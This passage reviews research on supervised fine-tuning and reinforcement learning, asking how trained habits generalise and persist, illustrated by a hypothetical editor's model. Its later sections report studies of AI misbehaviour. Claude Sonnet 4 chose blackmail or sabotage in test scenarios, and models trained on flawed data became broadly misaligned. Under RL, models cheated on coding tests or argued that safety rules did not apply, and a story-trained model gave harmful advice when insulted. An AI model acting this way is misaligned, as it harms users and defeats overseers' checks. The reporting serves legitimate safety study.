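Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program generated the Sokoban training data, which consisted of 3,981 positions, each with the correct move. Every training prompt used the words up, down, left and right for the moves. When a new prompt used 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, accuracy rose briefly during SFT and then fell to almost zero.

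The model might have forgotten how to solve the puzzle, or it might have ignored the new names. To test which, Lin and colleagues gave it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones. A seven-billion-weight Qwen model then succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but was using the old commands. The instructions had been the same in every demonstration, so the model could learn to reproduce the answers without using the instructions.

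To give it a reason, they replaced the four commands in each demonstration with random words and explained in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
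| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL after a little SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied commands nearly eliminated the failure on renamed moves without any RL. They did not help with harder puzzles, but reasoning did. In General Points, combining varied commands with reasoning also did better than RL on most tests, although a Llama model trained with RL solved 37% of five-card problems, compared with 23% for the combination.

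Fixed prompts clearly caused much of the failure that Chu and colleagues attributed to SFT. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that SFT can generalise as well as RL. The reasoning demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones, so the models trained with SFT were learning from good reasoning that RL had already produced. Some of the RL results were also easy to match. The Llama model trained with RL, for example, solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles. Finally, Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average score across the tests, including those with changed rules. Accuracy on changed rules rose and then collapsed during training, so the results depend heavily on which checkpoint is chosen, and a developer who doesn't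 know which changes users will make can't choose one this way.

For the editor, fifty demonstrations that all begin "Correct this paragraph" may teach the model to ignore any instruction in that position. Rewording the request fifty ways probably wouldn't help much, because the wording wouldn't change the correct response. In Sokoban, each change to the instructions also changed the correct response, so the model had to use them. The equivalent here would be for the editor to correct the same draft once for specialists and once for beginners, with each request naming the audience.

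### When a better start leads to a worse finish

A developer who plans to use RL has to decide when to stop SFT. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that the SFT checkpoint with the highest score is often not the best starting point for RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For one Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

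A higher score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not always lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning (RL). Eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score after SFT than two passes did, but a lower score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, because those solutions were close to what the model already wrote, but training on a random selection led to a better final model. With a Qwen model, SFT raised the initial score substantially but either left the final score unchanged or lowered it.

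In most experiments, two passes over half the demonstrations gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Some repetition is therefore worthwhile when demonstrations are few, and problems start only with more passes.

Kang and colleagues propose two better ways to choose a checkpoint. The first is its loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually climbs when the model trains too long on the same examples. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. If a model gets c of n attempts right, the estimate for k attempts is

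$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% on it and a pass@64 of about 69%. An ordinary score would count the problem as a near-total failure, but RL would have something to work with.

The study compared the predictors by how well each ranked the models by their performance after RL, with a rank correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. Among models given different amounts of SFT on the same kind of data, the ordinary score had a correlation of 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral, another open model. Held-out loss reached 0.94 and 0.90, and pass@64 reached 0.95 and 0.92. Pass@64 was also much better than the ordinary score at choosing between sets of demonstrations. Held-out loss is not useful for that choice because each set would need its own held-out examples.

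Held-out loss would suit the editor better than Pass@64, because it requires only a few spare demonstrations rather than a way to check 64 answers to every problem. The developer could keep back ten of the fifty corrections and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. But ten paragraphs give a noisy estimate, and coverage can worsen while the loss falls, as in the graph-reasoning task. Moreover, Kang and colleagues predicted accuracy in mathematics, not resemblance to an editor.

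### More SFT or less?

Two other studies varied the amount of SFT before RL and reached opposite conclusions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions that combined two skills. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The model can read who the chief editor is in the prompt, but has to remember the rest from training.

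Some models learned the two skills separately during SFT, from about 90,000 examples in total, while others trained on questions that combined the skills. Both groups then went through RL on combined questions. The hardest test used relationships that had never appeared in a training question. Over three runs, models that had learned the skills separately during SFT averaged 48.8% on this test, compared with 31.5% for models that had trained on combined questions during SFT. The two groups had similar scores on questions more like the training data.

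Cheng and colleagues then started RL from four points in the separate-skills training. RL did poorly when it started after 1,000 steps of SFT, where the loss was 0.44. It did far better from 2,000 steps and best from about 3,000, where the loss was 0.05. By 4,000 steps the loss was 0.0004, which means the model had practically memorised its examples, yet the results after RL were no worse.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes the opposite pattern in a model that navigates between simulated screens by clicking icons. The researchers trained versions of the model with SFT for one to five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the examples) and then with RL. The version with one epoch of SFT started RL with a lower reward, but it learned faster and settled at the highest level.

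Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy on new questions, while the screen-navigation result is the reward during RL training. A model that does better on familiar screens can do worse on new ones. Elsewhere in *GUI Exploration Lab*, a model with SFT alone scored 99% on familiar screens and 55% on unfamiliar ones, while a model trained by RL over whole journeys scored 67% and 63%. The ranking of one to five epochs might therefore differ on new screens. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues measured accuracy on separate benchmarks and still found that too much SFT did harm.

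The studies also measure training length in different units. An epoch can be any number of steps, and the navigation study tested nothing shorter than one epoch. That first epoch may already have taken the model past the undertrained stage that Cheng and colleagues saw at 1,000 steps. Both results could then lie on a single curve that rises and later falls, but the model with a loss of 0.0004 should have been well into the decline, and it wasn't.

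The navigation researchers suggest that a model with less SFT behaves in more varied ways, which gives RL more to choose from. But the model that answered questions about invented people became much more certain of its next token between 3,000 and 4,000 steps, with its average entropy falling from 0.129 to 0.071. RL worked just as well afterwards, so a confident model is not necessarily a bad starting point.

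The most convincing explanation is that the two studies used SFT for different purposes. The navigation model was trained on the same task in SFT and RL, as were the mathematics models that Kang and colleagues overtrained. The model in the biography study practised the component skills in SFT and had to combine them only in RL, so memorising the SFT examples didn't determine its answers to the RL questions. In one comparison, RL raised accuracy on unseen relationships from 26.1% to 33.1% for a model trained by SFT on combined questions, and from 22.4% to 50.5% for a model trained on the separate skills. The first model's smaller gain can't be due to a lack of room for improvement.

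This predicts that long SFT is harmful when it covers the same task as RL and mostly harmless when it covers the parts of that task. Neither study tested this directly, since each varied the length of SFT in only one of the two situations. If the prediction is right, a short SFT stage would be better for the editor's model, because SFT and RL would both consist of correcting paragraphs, making its situation like the navigation model's. But all these studies measured success by accuracy, and a model given less SFT also learns less of the editor's style for RL to preserve.

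### Mastering the parts is not enough

Cheng and colleagues say that RL can create new combinations of skills only if the model has first mastered each skill separately. *Primitives and Paths* gives reason to doubt that this mastery is either sufficient or strictly necessary. It proposes measuring, before RL, how often the model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts and how reliably it carries out each part when told what to do. If both are high, RL should make existing solutions more common. If the model can carry out the parts but almost never produces a whole solution, it may need demonstrations of whole solutions first. If it can't carry out the parts, it needs to learn them.

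In the accompanying experiment, one operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another, G, adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. F followed by G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem requires two to four operations, and a response earns a reward only if every step is right. The table shows the percentage of new problems that three small models solved on the first attempt, before and after the same RL training.

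| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only, plus 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

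In the top row, all three models carried out F and G almost perfectly on request, but only Gemma learned anything from RL. It could learn because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL enough successes to build on. The other two models learned a great deal from RL after a single pass through 100 demonstrations of the whole task.

The bottom row fits poorly with the idea of a strict prerequisite. Those models had seen G only inside combinations and almost always failed to carry it out alone. Yet they sometimes used it correctly within a full solution, and RL made such solutions much more common. The paper therefore does not claim that measuring the parts separately improves predictions once the rate of complete solutions is known.

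Cheng and colleagues also trained models on just 10% or 20% of the combined questions, so that they began RL with about the same accuracy as the model with separate skills. These models gained almost nothing from RL, while the model with separate skills nearly doubled its score. RL needs some successes, but models that succeed equally often can improve by different amounts depending on how they reach their answers. A memorised route to the answer may be of little use when the question changes.

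A developer could apply the test to the editor's model before running RL. The model would write 64 versions of each of 20 new drafts, and the editor would look for any acceptable ones among the 1,280 paragraphs. The amount of reading shows how heavily these experiments depend on automatic grading.

### From puzzles to a person

The demonstrators in these studies were almost never people. Claude wrote the Countdown solutions, search programs produced the Sokoban moves, and the reasoning about invented biographies came from templates. Much of the mathematics data that Kang and colleagues used came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Models and programs like these can produce thousands of examples in a uniform format with every step written out, whereas a human expert such as an editor usually provides only the finished paragraph.

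One small experiment suggests that this may matter. Cai and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on human-written solutions to competition problems before RL, and it solved 20.8% of test problems. When a stronger model first rewrote each solution to include a mistake and a recovery, the figure rose to 25.7%. The people who wrote the originals presumably made mistakes too, but left them out. However, the rewriting also turned human prose into a model's prose, which may be easier for another model to imitate. Separating the two effects would have required a comparison in which the stronger model rewrote the solutions without adding mistakes. Still, asking the editor to include a few rejected versions, with the reasons for rejecting them, would take little effort.

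The trained models were also small, with half a billion to 12 billion parameters. Larger models may need less help from demonstrations. Gandhi and colleagues found that, without priming, Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the four habits than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, though it still rarely backtracked. For a large model, demonstrations might matter less for teaching reasoning habits and more for passing on traits specific to the expert.

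None of these experiments measured that peculiarity. In Countdown, two experts who reach the target by different routes earn the same reward, and a model can abandon both methods for a third that works without losing reward. But two good editors can disagree about the same anecdote, and a model of one of them has to agree with that editor. The closest evidence comes from Claude's habits, two of which faded in one condition because they were less useful for winning the game. An editor's fondness for charming anecdotes could fade from a model in the same way if the reward model scores shorter paragraphs higher.

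## Experiments on how widely trained behaviour spreads and whether it lasts

Researchers study traits unrelated to accuracy by teaching a model an odd habit, such as mentioning goblins or avoiding spreadsheets, and then looking for it on new inputs or after more training. These habits are easy to trace because the model almost never showed them before this training. Most of these studies use SFT without RL, and language models wrote nearly all of the demonstrations.

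### Habits that stay with their examples

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, taught a four-billion-weight Qwen model to put its final answer in a box. All the demonstrations were maths questions with worked solutions. When the model then answered other questions, such as requests for gift advice, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. The demonstrations fitted "box the answers to maths questions" as well as "box every answer", and the model behaved as if it had learned the narrower rule.

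In a second version, every demonstrated response began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes the final answer. The share of boxed answers outside maths rose to 94.5%. It stayed high when the sentence could appear anywhere among the first five sentences, and it was 97.4% when the boxed answer was left out of the loss. The model seems to have learned to write the sentence and then act on it, since it did not need practice at producing boxes.

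The content of the sentence was only part of the cause. When De la Fuente and Conmy replaced it with one that doesn't mention boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside maths, which kept about three fifths of the original gain. With other filler sentences, the rate ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. One untested possibility is that any fixed opening makes a new response look like the training responses, and the model then follows their pattern to the end.

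Boxing is also an odd test of giving reasons, because "I always do this" states a policy without giving a reason for it. The same paper has a richer test, in which a Qwen model learned to give weight to animal suffering. The training examples were ordinary questions about food, clothing, pets and pest control. In one set, the responses justified their advice by citing the animals' capacity to suffer. In another, a model had rewritten the responses to keep the advice but justify it on ordinary practical grounds. On 200 new prompts, the models trained on explanations about suffering expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on the practical explanations. They did not mention animals when asked about coding or factual science.

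The judge in that test scored how much concern a response expressed, so a model trained to talk about suffering had an advantage even if its advice was no different. For our editor, the equivalent would be a model that explains its cuts as the editor does but makes different cuts.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where doing so would help it reach a goal. In Anthropic's study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up similar opportunities for misconduct, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using instructions that encouraged the assistant to reflect on its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it explained why more often in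 the second. Training on the second set cut the rate to about 3%.

A third set was less similar to the test: a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The training thus transferred to a new kind of task, from giving advice to taking actions, and this transfer involved judgement more than style.

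It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasons. The most important step in producing the advice was a rewrite, in which Claude revised each response to fit the document that sets out its intended character. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. But such a rewrite can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it. The set was also small only by a developer's standards, since it was more than 400 times as large as the editor's fifty paragraphs, which come to perhaps 7,000 tokens.

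### Habits that spread too far

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported the opposite problem, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw nobody had asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not have this effect, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Since the flawed code alone did not cause the change, the model must have learned something from the context, perhaps that the assistant was deceiving its users.

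Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect also occurs with subjects other than code. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers never did. For example, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

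They also used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that was most active on text from morally dubious characters, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the models trained on bad advice. On this account, the 6,000 wrong answers made the model more likely to act as a kind of character it had already learned in pretraining.

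RL also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four subjects. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard version, although GPT-4o had shown no such gap under SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial model matters more in RL because RL trains on the model's own responses.

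An editor's demonstrations are less uniform than the bad advice in these experiments, all of which a language model wrote to one specification. When Wang and colleagues trained on natural data from humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Fifty real corrections may therefore be weaker evidence of a particular character than fifty synthetic ones would be.

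Models also differ greatly in how far a narrow lesson spreads. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained adapters for eight open models on 13 data sets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after it, the score is

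$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Averaged over behaviours and data sets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Controls that used the same prompts with good responses scored close to zero.

Ministral's extreme score may partly reflect plain incompetence, because the model also lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability. The adapter reached only some parts of the Qwen model, because 48 of its 64 layers use a different mechanism from the one the adapter normally modifies. That could explain why Qwen hardly changed. If so, the same fifty corrections and adapter settings could have a strong effect on one model and almost none on another.

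Domingues and colleagues also found that a single overall score can hide what has changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A developer who gives the editor's model one score for resemblance could miss, for example, that it matches the editor's rhythm but cuts the wrong things.

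### The setting in which the model learns

Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt used in training largely determines how widely a new behaviour spreads. Without instructions, a model acts as a default persona, the familiar helpful assistant. Other prompts bring out other personas, but the default persona influences them all. Training under a prompt close to the default should therefore change behaviour under all prompts, while training under a distant prompt should mostly change behaviour under that prompt.

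Researchers trained copies of a Qwen model and a Llama model, teaching each copy one of four habits under one of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. One habit was to mention goblins whatever the user asked. For each trained model, the researchers subtracted the habit's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large gap means the habit appeared mainly under the training prompt. They also measured, before training, how much the model's internal activity under each prompt differed from its activity with no prompt. Training prompts with larger differences tended to produce larger gaps, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

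Even the higher correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so Zhao and colleagues also tried moving a prompt closer to the default. They first trained the Qwen model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, then trained it under the mentor prompt to exploit weak tests in coding tasks. The gap was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step, so the habit had spread completely. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of moving the prompt, because the gap for flattery also shrank in a control that barely moved it. When they first trained the model to treat two unrelated personas alike, that gap fell from 26.0 to 16.9, compared with a fall to 5.6 when they moved the mentor prompt to the default.

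Their account suggests that one way to confine a habit is to keep the default persona unchanged while training under another prompt. One method adds a KL penalty only when there is no system prompt. The other, called replay, mixes in responses that the original model wrote without a system prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, each model mentioned goblins after learning to do so under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

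| Training | Qwen, same prompt | Qwen, other prompts | Llama, same prompt | Llama, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| With KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| With replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 64.7 | 5.4 |

Both methods removed about nine tenths of the spread without any loss under the training prompt. In RL on coding problems with a faulty grader, a similar penalty cut cheating from 49.8% to 0.2% under the training prompt. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, nearly as much as without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The runs varied by several points, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in cheating.

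The choice of goblins refers to a real case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The reward for the playful style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. As with backtracking in Countdown, RL strengthened a habit that earned reward, though here nobody had meant to reward it. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

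Whether the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality depends on the measure. Most mentions of goblins occurred with that personality, as expected under the persona account when a prompt is distinctive. But during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, starting from a much lower level. OpenAI suggests that reusing responses from RL as demonstrations in later training can spread such a tic further. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, a model that never had the Nerdy personality and mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did.

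### Learning from characters in stories

A model can also pick up a behaviour, and the condition that triggers it, from characters in a small share of the stories it is trained to write. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, fewer than 2%, the person asking becomes rude and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice. After GPT-4.1 was trained to write these stories, it gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite.

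Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to an expert's judgement. The adviser in these stories always gave good help with spreadsheets, but in some stories the adviser's posture and gestures hinted at a like or dislike of the work. The researchers then asked the trained models to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. Models trained on neutral stories picked the spreadsheet task 43% of the time, compared with 66% for models trained on stories that hinted at liking and 16% for models trained on stories that hinted at dislike. The way the adviser behaved therefore affected the models' choice between tasks, even though no character in the stories had made such a choice.

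The preference carried over only partly to other tasks. Given a choice between logic puzzles and comforting films or books, models trained on neutral stories picked the puzzles 36% of the time, while models trained to like spreadsheets picked them 61% of the time. Training models to dislike spreadsheets had little effect, lowering the figure only to 32%.

Whether the trained model picked up a trait depended heavily on which character had it. In one set of stories, helpful advisers began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive advisers began talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The trained model showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed this preference. The model had therefore learned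 both habits and associated each with a type of character.

The resemblance could be superficial. When the stories differed only in a mug or sweatshirt that hinted at the adviser's university, the model adopted the habits of advisers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of other advisers 21.7% of the time. Someone designing the training set would probably not expect such a detail to affect what the model learns.

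### What would make one editor's quirks spread or stay put

The boxing and goblin experiments seem to disagree because they measured different kinds of spread. The boxing demonstrations covered only maths, and the habit stayed there when the model was tested on other subjects. The goblin habit was demonstrated on all sorts of requests, and it turned up everywhere in a test that changed the system prompt. A developer can probably influence the two kinds of spread separately, by choosing the range of subjects in the demonstrations and the prompt used with them.

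If the editor's fifty paragraphs all come from gardening columns, the model may learn to avoid opening adverbs only when it writes about gardening. Using paragraphs on ten subjects would make that less likely, and so would adding a note to each correction that states the rule behind it. The model would then probably write similar notes, as it did in the boxing experiment, so the developer would need a way to separate them from the finished text. A ban on adverbs is easy to explain in a note, but for a cut anecdote the editor would have to explain how the anecdote affected that particular argument. It is unknown whether fifty such explanations would be enough to teach the model to judge as the editor does.

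Training with no special instructions should make the editor's voice appear in everything the model writes, including emails and perhaps answers to coding questions. Training under a distinctive prompt, while replaying the original model's ordinary responses, should limit the voice to one mode that the editor can switch on. Zhao and colleagues tested only explicit system prompts, and a prompt may have less control over habits that the model associates with the draft itself or the earlier conversation.

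The editor's character could also matter. The model may readily adopt the habits of a patient editor, who resembles the default assistant, but show a scathing editor's habits mainly when something in the prompt calls for them. But fifty corrections that cut ruthlessly and never explain might instead teach the model to be curt with everyone. In the emergent misalignment experiments, stating an innocent purpose for the insecure code prevented broader misalignment. Similarly, including the writer's wish for severe cuts in the request might keep the model from being severe in other contexts.

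### Training that washes habits out

A developer may want to train a model on something else after it has learned the right habits. De la Fuente and Conmy tested how this affects two versions of a large Qwen model that other researchers had trained to take a philosophical view of impermanence. Their original training had made both versions less likely to act harmfully in their own interest in fictional scenarios. One version had gone through SFT on responses by Claude. The other had trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a stage known as midtraining, before going through SFT.

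Both versions were then trained on the original Qwen model's answers to generic requests, none of which opposed the philosophy. At the worst point, the version with SFT alone had still lost 88% of the difference between its behaviour and the original model's, while the version with midtraining had lost 39%. For example, if SFT had cut the rate of misconduct from 60% to 10%, an 88% loss would bring it back up to 54% and a 39% loss to about 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between the versions may not be exactly this large.

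Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, recovered as the effects of the philosophy training faded. Developers could miss this kind of loss, because they usually check that a model's abilities have survived further training.

The scores had dropped because of who wrote the demonstrations. For the animal-welfare trait and one other, de la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the model itself rewrite the same responses. Training on the model's own rewrites preserved more of its science score, but training on GPT-4.1's gave a stronger trait. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while those by a larger Qwen model did not. So training on text unlike the model's own seems to cause the damage, however good that text is. A human editor's prose may differ from the model's just as much. Asking the model to paraphrase the corrections would reduce the damage but also remove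 much of the style they were meant to teach.

Mixing in the model's own responses to unrelated requests avoids most of this trade-off. When de la Fuente and Conmy did this from the start of SFT, the impermanence model regained most of its lost science score and kept the new behaviour. Adding the same responses after SFT also restored the score, but the behaviour eroded. Sonnet's responses to the same requests did not restore the score at all. For the editor's model, the developer would generate a batch of ordinary responses from the model before training and mix the fifty corrections among them. The right proportion for such a small set is an open question.

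Later training can also wash out unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to fully reverse the misalignment caused by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This gives little assurance that behaviour taught with fifty examples would survive a later round of ordinary training.

### Repeated rounds of training

A model may also train on text that an earlier version of it wrote. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a trait grow, fade or stay the same. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone. In each round of SFT, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on responses from the previous round's model.

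In most runs, the trait stayed level or faded. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the mystical tone held steady, and in one series it lasted at least 20 rounds. Results with smaller sets were erratic. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism and 30 or 40 responses per round, the trait grew stronger, but with 26 initial examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues repeated the run in which the trait grew ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seeds, and the trait never grew again. In a version that used documents instead of conversations, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

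Results differed with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's response as preferred over the original model's. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits often grew to an extreme. The growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original weights.

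SFT trains the model to match the previous version, so small copying losses can add up, but nothing pushes the trait beyond its current level. Repeated DPO trains the model to give responses that are further from the original model's each time. Someone who regularly retrains a personal model on its own approved output would therefore face less risk of exaggeration if each round started from the original weights. The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait and a language model as judge. They also used synthetic traits that are cruder than a person's style, and copying could erase a subtle habit long before a judge detected the loss.

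### Reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite

The later training in those experiments was neutral towards the habit or copied it, but RL can also reward a model for breaking with what it learned. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They taught it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The training used synthetic documents, then SFT, then RL with a judge that scored how well each answer followed these rules. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before.

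The researchers then ran RL that rewarded either cheating on coding tasks or answering harmful requests. The taste in cheese mostly survived both kinds of training. The preference for America often faded, even in runs where nothing in the reward opposed it and in runs where a judge still rewarded following the rules. This fading fits poorly with the formula for RL with a KL penalty, under which a habit that doesn't affect the reward stays as likely as it was before. Either the reward affected the preference indirectly, or weight changes that served another purpose altered it as a side effect. An editor's harmless quirks could be lost in the same way, and nobody could predict which ones.

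When the reward directly opposed a rule, the models mostly came to follow the reward. On coding problems with tests that contradicted the task, RL raised the original model's rate of cheating from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned never to game an evaluation learned to cheat as well. Mixing in questions about the rules, with rewards for good answers, did not reduce the cheating. The models also came to answer harmful requests nearly as often as the original model did after the same RL, though this took longer to develop. They could still cite the rule, but they had changed their judgement of what it covered, and in their written reasoning they usually argued that it did not apply to the case at hand.

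Some effects of the teaching lasted on tasks outside the RL training. After the same RL on coding, the taught models cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks that could be gamed, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used grateful phrases. Part of this pattern existed before the opposing RL, when the lessons had reduced cheating on the writing tasks but not on one of the two sets of coding tasks. On that set, RL may have encouraged cheating where the lessons had never reduced it, rather than erasing what they taught.

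Khursheed and colleagues also varied whether the model learned a reason for the rules. One version gave no reason, one said that the rules applied because the document assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the interests of America. The three versions held up about equally well. This is compatible with the gains from explained responses in *Teaching Claude Why*, because those explanations dealt with particular choices, while these gave one general and rather strained justification for all the rules. The result suggests that adding a statement of principles to the editor's corrections would not protect their effect from a reward that favours something else. However, Khursheed and colleagues ran the initial training only once for each version and used a single model of modest size.

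Khursheed and colleagues cite studies with mixed results on whether trained behaviour lasts, largely because the later training differed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through RL, and that behaviour kept improving. But they had chosen RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the earlier training. Khursheed and colleagues also cite evidence that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later RL for capabilities. In other work they cite, some effects of midtraining disappeared during later capabilities training, and in still other work a small share of conflicting examples erased them.

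*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an experiment that reverses the usual order, first using RL to strengthen a model's beneficial traits and then training it to give bad health advice. The model got worse on health questions, but its scores on three broader tests of good behaviour fell by only 0.07 to 0.16, less than those of a model without the RL. Khursheed and colleagues describe the comparison model as having had the same amount of training, but it was the model from before RL, so the result can't separate the effect of the beneficial traits from the effect of RL in general. If RL of any kind makes behaviour harder to change afterwards, an expert's habits might be safer if the demonstrations come after RL rather than before it, but nobody has tested that order with one person's examples.

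## What developers report about small demonstration sets in released models

Companies often publish reports on how they trained the models they release. These reports cover larger models and longer RL than most experiments do, but their evidence is observational. A developer who changes the demonstrations, the reward and the base model between versions can't tell which one made the difference. Developers also write mostly about what worked. Verma, whose book is organised around failed runs, complains that research papers leave out failures.

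### Forty labellers and one reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion weights, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors themselves. That is an average of about 325 demonstrations per contractor, more than six times our editor's fifty.

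After SFT on these demonstrations, the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gap between two responses' rewards is the log odds that a labeller prefers the first, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. The last stage was RL on 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

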